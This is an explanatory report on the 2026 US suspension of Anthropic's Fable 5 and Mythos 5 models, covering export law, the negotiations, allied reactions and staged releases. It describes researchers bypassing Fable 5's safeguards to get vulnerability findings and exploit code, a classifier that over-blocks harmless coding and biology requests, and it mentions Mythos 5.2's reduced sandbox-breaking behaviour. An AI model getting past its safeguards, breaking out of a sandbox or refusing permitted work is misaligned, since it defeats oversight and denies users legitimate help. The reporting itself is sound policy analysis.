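The American in London is the least obvious case. Anthropic described the order as covering foreign nationals, so under that description he could have kept a personal account. But the letter's published wording covers any destination in the world as well as any foreign person. Using the firm's account raises a further problem, because the firm is British and therefore a foreign person itself.

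Under ordinary export rules, the Texas engineer's Indian nationality would matter because many licence requirements depend on the country. The letter covered every country, so a Canadian or a German in his position would also have lost access, though a Briton with a green card would have kept it.

The automated tool would probably take the most work. A program has no nationality, so the firm would have to trace the people and systems that send it input or receive its output. The tool could continue if it runs in Texas and only the American engineer there sees the results, but posting Fable 5's comments to a page that the London team reads would be a problem. In the National Law Review alert, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect connections like this, including software that switches to the newest model automatically and outside suppliers that might keep sending requests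 to a suspended model.

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June over the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

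Anthropic would have had to make these checks for all its customers. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Legion's complaint, as reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The American in Texas would have lost access even though the letter did not bar her. The letter of 26 June avoided part of this problem for Mythos 5 by naming approved organisations and covering their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

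### How this power compares with pre-release testing

An export letter works much faster than a test and, unlike a test, is binding. AISI spent two to three days on Fable 5's safeguards alone. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the launch, and both models were offline the same evening. That speed is useful if a model has become dangerous without warning, but it leaves little time to find out whether the danger is real.

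In the 2018 Act, Congress called for an export control system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely". The June letter contained no technical findings, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Testers usually give better reasons than this. AISI, for example, publishes methods and success rates for many of its tests.

The government has also not said how a test result would lead to a restriction. Hoefer argues that officials have to choose between two standards. They could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available models do not, or they could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic used the first standard to defend Fable 5, saying that other public models could find the same flaws. Congress gave this view some support when it wrote in the Act that controls imposed by one country are generally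 less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources. The case for the stricter standard is that a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

A developer does not need to appeal an AISI test, because it can publish its disagreement and release the model anyway. An export letter is much harder to fight, because the U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, wrote that licensing decisions were "final and unreviewable" under a similar exemption in an earlier export law.

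Despite the exemption, a challenger can still argue in court that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, though such claims are usually harder to win. Legion made the first argument, saying that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A London customer may also have little claim against the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) warns that most contracts with AI companies let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations.

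AISI's tests don't restrict anyone's access. The letter of 12 June made no exception for allied citizens, companies or governments. AISI was evaluating the two models when the order came, and The Next Web reported that AISI lost access along with everyone else.

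## What happened when the United States suspended two Claude models in June 2026?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and by that night Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Much of what the public knows about those weeks comes from Anthropic's blog and from unnamed officials and company insiders, and these accounts conflict in several places.

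### From the launch to the shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told officials the planned launch date several times and that nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic also claims to have received explicit approval. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic did not legally need approval, because the executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review.

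The events that led to the suspension began at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past some of its safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account of the call to two sources familiar with Amazon. Jassy reportedly also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

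Anthropic later confirmed that the research was Amazon's. Amazon itself has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was told in a call at 1pm Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details. Anthropic left them running. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, then phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21pm, and users lost access by about 10pm. The 90-minute deadline that Legion LegalTech later cited in its lawsuit therefore seems to have come from the 1pm call.

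### Why Americans lost access too

The letter barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The company said it could not check nationality in real time, so this was the only way to be sure of complying that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick may have wanted the models to go offline for Americans too, even though the government was using an export law. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei phoned Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

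The shutdown also affected the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which was using the newest Mythos model, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

### The dispute over the evidence

Officials gave several reasons for the order. The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the two models, but it did not explain why these models in particular were dangerous, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

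In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official cited the jailbreak on the night of the order but added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. The official said that might take a few weeks. Even if Anthropic repaired the jailbreak, it could do little about the security of the government's systems.

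Anthropic gave its fullest reply on 30 June. By its account, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

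Anthropic had been more dismissive in its first statement, on the night of the shutdown. It wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention exploit code. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, anyone using the bypass could have got the same help from another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic has some support from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.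 It is unclear from news reports how many of them had read Amazon's research.

Anthropic's tests also do not show whether a skilled attacker could have developed the bypass into something more dangerous. Anthropic disclosed on 9 June that AISI's testers had got further before launch. Yet the officials who explained the order to reporters cited Amazon's work. If Anthropic has described the Amazon report accurately, the government acted on the weaker of two known bypasses.

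In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control agency BIS, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Another official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the letter. Neither official gave any results.

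### Security reasons and political ones

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in conflict for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given a US business, and Anthropic went to court.

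Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the same night that some people in the industry therefore saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Other critics blamed Anthropic, which had spent two months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump who had previously called the company "woke", denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, as did a White House official who spoke to Axios.

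An older security dispute also concerned who could use Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the report is right, some officials wanted controls before Amazon had found anything.

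The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign customer. A source close to the company said Anthropic had cut off the customer, a global telecoms firm, without any such threat. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have resolved the concern about Mythos, because selected customers received Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted.

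The treatment of OpenAI suggests that the security concern was real. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so. Anthropic instead received an order with penalties attached, which officials say was because it had turned down their request. Sacks said Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026). The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

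But officials also complained about Anthropic's manner. One told Axios "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the answer might simply be a change of attitude, so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". A company cannot test its model against that standard. No published document shows that officials meant to punish Anthropic. They were probably worried about the model, and bad relations probably made a compromise harder to reach that Friday.

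### The negotiations and the return

Talks began the next day, Saturday, when Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). Senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Press reports said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts think no company can currently build. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled.

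On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul said he was confident the models would return within days. Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that both were still offline, so any account that says they returned on 18 June is wrong.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick's letter of 26 June approved more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, and critics complained that the administration's way of choosing "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque.

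Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and the cloud companies restored access soon after. Subscribers could at first use only half their weekly allowance on it. This limit seems to have been commercial, since even at launch Anthropic had planned to restrict Fable 5 on subscription plans because it was unsure it could meet demand.

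News reports give different lengths for the suspension. The United States lifted the controls 18 days after issuing the directive, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days. Axios called it a "20-day showdown", which is correct if both 12 June and 1 July are counted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) rounds it up to about three weeks. Bove's "two weeks" is too short for Fable 5 but fits the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June.

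Not everyone who had lost access to Mythos 5 regained it when the controls ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government about its other American and foreign partners. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described the decision as closing the remaining gap, but that was true only of Fable 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to its foreign partners, but it still consulted the government before doing so.

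### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases. That figure comes from Anthropic and covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a new attack.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they have since launch. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish a new percentage when it introduced the classifier. Some users soon complained of restricted coding help and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers everywhere therefore regained access to a somewhat more limited product than they had before the suspension.

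Lutnick and Anthropic described the agreement differently. In the table, Lutnick's version comes from his letter of 30 June, reported by Reuters in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), and from his posts on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's version comes from its blog post of 30 June.

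| Subject | Lutnick | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why the controls ended | BIS evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models | Anthropic fixed a minor bypass, working closely with the government |
| The government's role | To "analyze and approve" Fable 5 | To test the safeguards and collaborate on research |
| Future models | Anthropic will work with the government on protocols for them | The government gets early access to the most significant models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff and computing power to help test them |
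| Misuse | Anthropic will detect security risks and report malicious activity | Anthropic will report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them |
| What happens next | The department may require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments | The industry needs a shared voluntary standard, and later regulation that applies equally to every developer |

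"Approve" is a strong word here because the government's own executive order does not authorise mandatory pre-clearance. Anthropic presented its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, while Lutnick treated his list as conditions. Anthropic's post did not mention that he could reimpose the controls. In July, Kessler told Congress more bluntly that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Developers can still decline that process, but they now have to consider the risk of controls like those imposed on Anthropic.

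In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also argued that developers could hardly release anything new if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed a scale that scores jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to find and use, but the scale does not set a threshold at which a government should recall a model.

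### The part played by CAISI and AISI

It is unclear whether CAISI, the US testing centre, was involved in the decision to suspend the models. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that risk assessment was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI. In S&P Global's report of the exchange, he did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's findings before Lutnick sent the letter. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required.

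CAISI had more influence on the models' return than on their suspension. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes, and that the heads of various agencies then gradually approved the result. Restoring the models therefore involved more of the government than suspending them, because Lutnick had not needed sign-off from other departments to impose the controls.

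Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the old safeguards were very good but still wanted this particular weakness fixed. If so, its opinion of the old safeguards supports Anthropic's argument that the order was an overreaction.

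No published account describes AISI as having a role in either decision. On 12 June, Anthropic cited AISI's testing to defend Fable 5, but it did not mention that testing in the post announcing the model's return. Axios' account of the negotiations names the American agencies involved and no foreign ones. Neither Anthropic nor Axios mentions AISI testing the new classifier before Fable 5 went back on sale in Britain.

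## What do users in other countries lose when a model is suspended or held back?

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, most customers lost a model they had been using for three days and went back to an older one. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software lost more, and the foreign ones waited longest to get it back. Foreign users can also have to wait for a model that no government has suspended, because developers release their most capable models in stages and have sometimes given Americans access first.

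### Subscribers, software firms and cyber defenders

Anthropic kept its other models running, so someone using Fable 5 in the Claude app could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. If a program requested Fable 5 by name from Anthropic's servers, those requests would now fail, and someone had to change the program to use a different model unless it already had a backup.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much money or working time users lost. The evidence consists of a lawsuit, an anecdote from the software industry, and advice from lawyers and consultants.

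Ordinary subscribers probably lost little. They went without Fable 5 for 19 days, as did Americans. According to Anthropic, when the model came back, most subscription plans included it only until 7 July, and after that users had to pay for it with credits.

Firms that had built Fable 5 into their products or internal tools had a harder time. In SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, recalls a conversation with the British head of a large cloud provider about the many organisations that had suffered "silent failures" over the weekend after the order. Their automated tools used the newest model by default and stopped working when it disappeared. A person who sees an error message can choose another model, but a program that checks code overnight may fail for days before anyone notices. The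 story is second-hand, and Upadhyaya doesn't say how many firms were affected or how many hours they lost.

The most specific claim of harm comes from Legion LegalTech, the Californian company that sued the US government after its Canadian developers lost access. No court has yet tested its allegation, and one company's experience is weak evidence about foreign firms in general.

SC Magazine UK also reports that Fable 5 returned after the introduction of a "nationality-verification regime". Anthropic's account of the return mentions no such checks.

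Cyber defenders had the most to lose. Anthropic's Project Glasswing supplies Mythos models to organisations that maintain widely used software or run essential services. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

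The suspension came ten days later. Some new partners may never have used the model, because they first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, although Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by early June. Partners that had used it had no equal substitute, if Anthropic was right that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so partners that still had the older version may have been able to go back to it.

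At first, American and foreign partners both lost access to Mythos 5. Selected American organisations regained it on 26 June, but foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended, so the difference in treatment outlasted the order.

Some foreign companies gained indirect access to Claude Mythos 5 in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers on its Enterprise plan could scan their own code with the model through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of weaknesses and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. The announcement did not restrict the product to Americans, so a hospital software company in Munich could use it to check its code, but not to have Mythos 5 stage a practice attack on its network.

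### What contracts and backup models offer

Most contracts with AI companies let the provider suspend a service when regulations require it. Such a suspension does not break the contract, so a customer will find it hard to claim for lost work. Two days after the order, the law firm Mishcon de Reya advised organisations to find out what remedies they had, if any. It added that banks, hospitals and operators of essential infrastructure should expect questions from their regulators if they depend on a single foreign AI provider.

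Customers had no warning of this event, so they could hardly have negotiated better terms for it. Fiona Phillips, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, told SC Magazine UK that export controls on products such as computer chips generally set out the restrictions in advance, so businesses can plan their contracts around them.

The legal risk continued after Fable 5 became available again. Greenberg Traurig expected companies to face the same compliance problems with future models that raise national security concerns. A cautious American company might therefore withhold a new model from its London office even when no order is in force.

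The usual technical advice is to have a second model ready. Upadhyaya recommends that companies identify which processes depend on a model, prepare an alternative, and keep checking that important transactions still go through. This works well if one company's servers fail, but less well against an export order, because OpenAI and Google are subject to the same US law as Anthropic.

A British firm that switched to OpenAI after losing Fable 5 would have been shut out of the newest model again later in June, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It could still have used OpenAI's older models. Even Opus 4.8 stayed available only because the Commerce Department's letter did not name it. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that the cloud platforms foreign firms run their software on are also mostly American, so a backup model may depend on the United States in more than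 one way.

A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it when a closed model is suspended, but the two Chinese open-weight models AISI tested were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks. Such models may be good enough to summarise contracts or draft emails, but the gap matters more to a security team facing attackers who use the latest models. Mishcon de Reya wrote in June that no British model could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

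### How a staged release sorts users by country

If a developer first releases a model to a few selected users, mostly organisations from its own country, most users in other countries have to wait, even without a ban. The table compares four releases from 2026.

| Model | Who chose the first users | First users | Who waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, mostly American | Most foreign organisations until June or later; the EU's cybersecurity agency until September |
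| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, with the US government's approval | A small number of vetted partners | The general public, still waiting on 1 July |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic, while coordinating wider access with the US government | Vetted American organisations | Foreign organisations; applications for access had opened by 9 November |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | A limited set of organisations | Paying ChatGPT users, for a matter of days; no reported delay by country |

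The early Mythos partners included the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*. Britain's AISI was an exception, with access for testing from the start. The EU had to lobby for access, and in late May Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access it would be, and the June order complicated the talks, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

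On 10 September, the report quoted a European Commission spokesperson confirming that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and more than three months after it made the offer. In June, TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* cited a Financial Times report that named ENISA among the organisations with access, alongside NATO and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. ENISA's later wait suggests that months can pass between an offer of access and actual use of the model.

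By the time ENISA could use Mythos 5, Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, which the agency was not going to get. A single version can make a considerable difference. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a test in which models look for software flaws that other people have already found and published. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. The test covers 1,829 flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), so the newer model found about 200 more. Anthropic ran the test itself, and published flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones, but an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in the company's own scans.

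OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected on X, writing, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," according to Sobhan. OpenAI had a commercial reason to complain, since it could not sell the model widely in the meantime. If this process became the default for powerful models, a foreign customer such as a Japanese bank would need approval from American officials as well as from OpenAI, and it would have little influence over those officials. The reports describe the first partners as vetted or government-approved but do not give their nationalities. Americans also had to wait for the public launch, so the case does not show that OpenAI favoured them.

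Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for vetted American organisations only, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Russian by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The government had lifted the June export controls two months earlier, so those controls did not require Anthropic to exclude foreign organisations, including AISI.

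Anthropic had eased the restriction by the time it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Security teams could apply for either version through its Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists had a similar scheme for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic describes the schemes as open to vetted organisations and mentions no nationality requirement, but its description does not include how many foreign applicants it accepts. AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release.

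Defenders without access to Mythos can use Fable 5.2, the version for the general public, but its classifiers block tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) and writing exploits. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 did, so legitimate users should run into the limits less often.

A company can release a powerful model without obviously dividing access by country, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would release the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

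### Do defenders need a head start?

Developers justify staged release mainly by saying that defenders need time. A model that is very good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. If the people who maintain important software receive it first, they can repair many of the flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. On 2 June Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. In August it described Project Glasswing as giving defenders a "window of time" to make these repairs.

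This is a good reason to keep such a model from the general public for a while, because a developer cannot tell which of millions of anonymous customers are criminals. It is a much weaker reason to keep the model from an allied country's cybersecurity agency, which is one of the defenders meant to benefit. After Anthropic made its offer, ENISA waited more than half as long as the shorter estimate of the time rivals would need to catch up.

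A better argument for starting with Americans is that much of the world's software comes from American companies, so when Microsoft or Google repairs a flaw, users in Lisbon and Seoul receive the repair too. Many Glasswing partners also maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on, so foreign users can benefit a lot from the programme without joining it.

But those partners will not examine everything. An American vendor may never learn of a tax authority's own software, or of the equipment a regional water company has connected to its network over 20 years. Users also remain exposed until they install a repair, and the repair can help attackers. Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, says in its post *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that attackers can often work out what the flaw was within hours by comparing the old and new versions of a program.

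Security is another argument for limiting access to a small group. Every new organisation with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse the model, and US officials suspected one South Korean Glasswing partner of links to China. This risk justifies checking each organisation carefully, but not using nationality in place of the check, since an American company may have worse security than the German cybersecurity agency.

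Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing the many flaws Mythos models find had become harder than finding them. More users could add to the backlog, particularly for open-source projects that depend on volunteers. They could also help to reduce it, because many partners use Mythos to write repairs as well as to find flaws. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need advanced cyber tools. In June it had 200 partners, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

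### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A security emergency in October tested the head-start argument in practice. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the programming language PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server software is known. In August, Ryan Austin, a researcher at the Californian security firm Calif, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two serious flaws in PHP. Mint's *Explained* reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them independently some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both flaws involved PHP failing to clean up memory properly after an error, and could let an attacker run code on a website's server without a password.

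A PHP developer had raised concerns about this kind of error during a 2024 audit. The developers put off fixing it because nobody had produced a working attack and a fix risked breaking existing websites. AI later did the laborious work of showing that an attack was possible.

The people who knew about the flaws agreed to keep them secret until the PHP developers could publish a fix on 21 October. But Amazon later found that someone had tried to use the flaws against one of its decoy systems on 17 October, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Amazon does not know how that person learned of them. Details then leaked on 20 October.

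Attacks rose quickly after the PHP vulnerability was announced. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and the total then reached millions, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Governments in Finland and the Netherlands took public websites offline as a precaution. In Japan, the Finance Ministry and the bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some online services, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider shutting down affected systems.

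These shutdowns were disruptive, but most were precautions, not the result of successful attacks. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no break-in by 22 October. This may be partly because servers commonly place programs at random locations in memory, which makes this kind of attack unreliable. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers with links to China had attacked targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. One break-in reached a network linked to the US government.

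The case supports the head-start argument. Researchers found the flaws about two months before the first attack that Amazon detected, and the PHP developers had time to prepare a repair. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, AI found the flaws before attackers did. A Californian firm made the discovery with an American model, and foreign websites also benefited, as those who argue for starting with American defenders would expect.

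The emergency is weaker evidence that allies suffered because they had less access to AI. Nobody has shown that a Finnish or Japanese agency would have found the flaws with a better model, or that delaying the release of GPT-5.6 left anyone unprotected. American organisations also had to rush to install the patch, and the most serious break-in Corvin reports was on an American network. The emergency had more to do with the leak and how quickly each organisation could update its servers than with access to AI.

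The timing should still worry governments that have to wait for new models. Wiz found the same flaws within weeks of Calif, which suggests that others with similar models, including attackers, could have found them too. Less than three months passed between the flaws' discovery and their repair, and ENISA waited longer than that between Anthropic's offer and its first use of Mythos 5.

The secrecy agreement also created insiders and outsiders. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, by the website-protection company Akamai, explains that advance notice lets security suppliers prepare defences for their customers. When an insider breaks the agreement, outsiders become vulnerable before they know there is a problem. Akamai and Fastly compete in this market and were both criticising other companies for acting too early, but the danger they describe applies to anyone who learns of a flaw late. An allied country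 without a model like Mythos has fewer ways to find such a flaw in its own systems, so it depends more on being told.

### OpenAI's work with NATO

OpenAI has supplied some allied defenders directly. At NATO Edge, a defence technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, it announced that it was working with NATO's communications and information agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that the access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access scheme for defenders. NATO staff can use it to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm that flaws are real and test repairs.

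OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work. That suggests more than a small trial, although the figure includes the models' input as well as their output and doesn't show how many flaws they found. OpenAI also has partnerships with ENISA and with the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine uses its tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

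These arrangements show that an American company can vet foreign defenders and supply them with powerful cyber tools. This weakens the case for temporarily limiting such tools to American users, although it is unclear from the announcement whether NATO receives new models on the same day as American customers. NATO's access also depends on OpenAI's willingness and on US law, which in June made no exception for allied institutions.

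## How did allied governments respond?

The British government reportedly asked the United States to exempt British users from the order of 12 June 2026. The European Commission objected to discrimination against partners. France and India wanted access that Washington could not cut off overnight, and Canada's prime minister said countries should rely less on a few American models. No published account shows that any of these allies regained access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before the United States lifted the controls for everyone on 30 June.

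### Britain's request for an exemption

*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street officials phoned people across the US administration to ask for a "carve-out", or exemption, for Britain. One person with knowledge of the talks confirmed the effort but said there were "security issues to consider".

Washington's answer became public through unnamed sources. One told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) describes this source as close to President Trump, so the remark may not have been an official reply. In the New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), an administration official called an exemption for any country,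 even a G7 member, "completely illogical".

The Post also reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had made the request himself. His spokesman told Politico that the government had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. Officials may have approached the White House informally, without a formal request from Starmer, which would fit both the denial and the reports of phone calls.

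Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly used the shutdown to argue for "sovereign AI capability". He said Britain had lost the most advanced AI in the world through "a decision taken in another country". He added that the British treated every other threat to their sovereignty "with deadly seriousness" but had not learnt to treat this one the same way.

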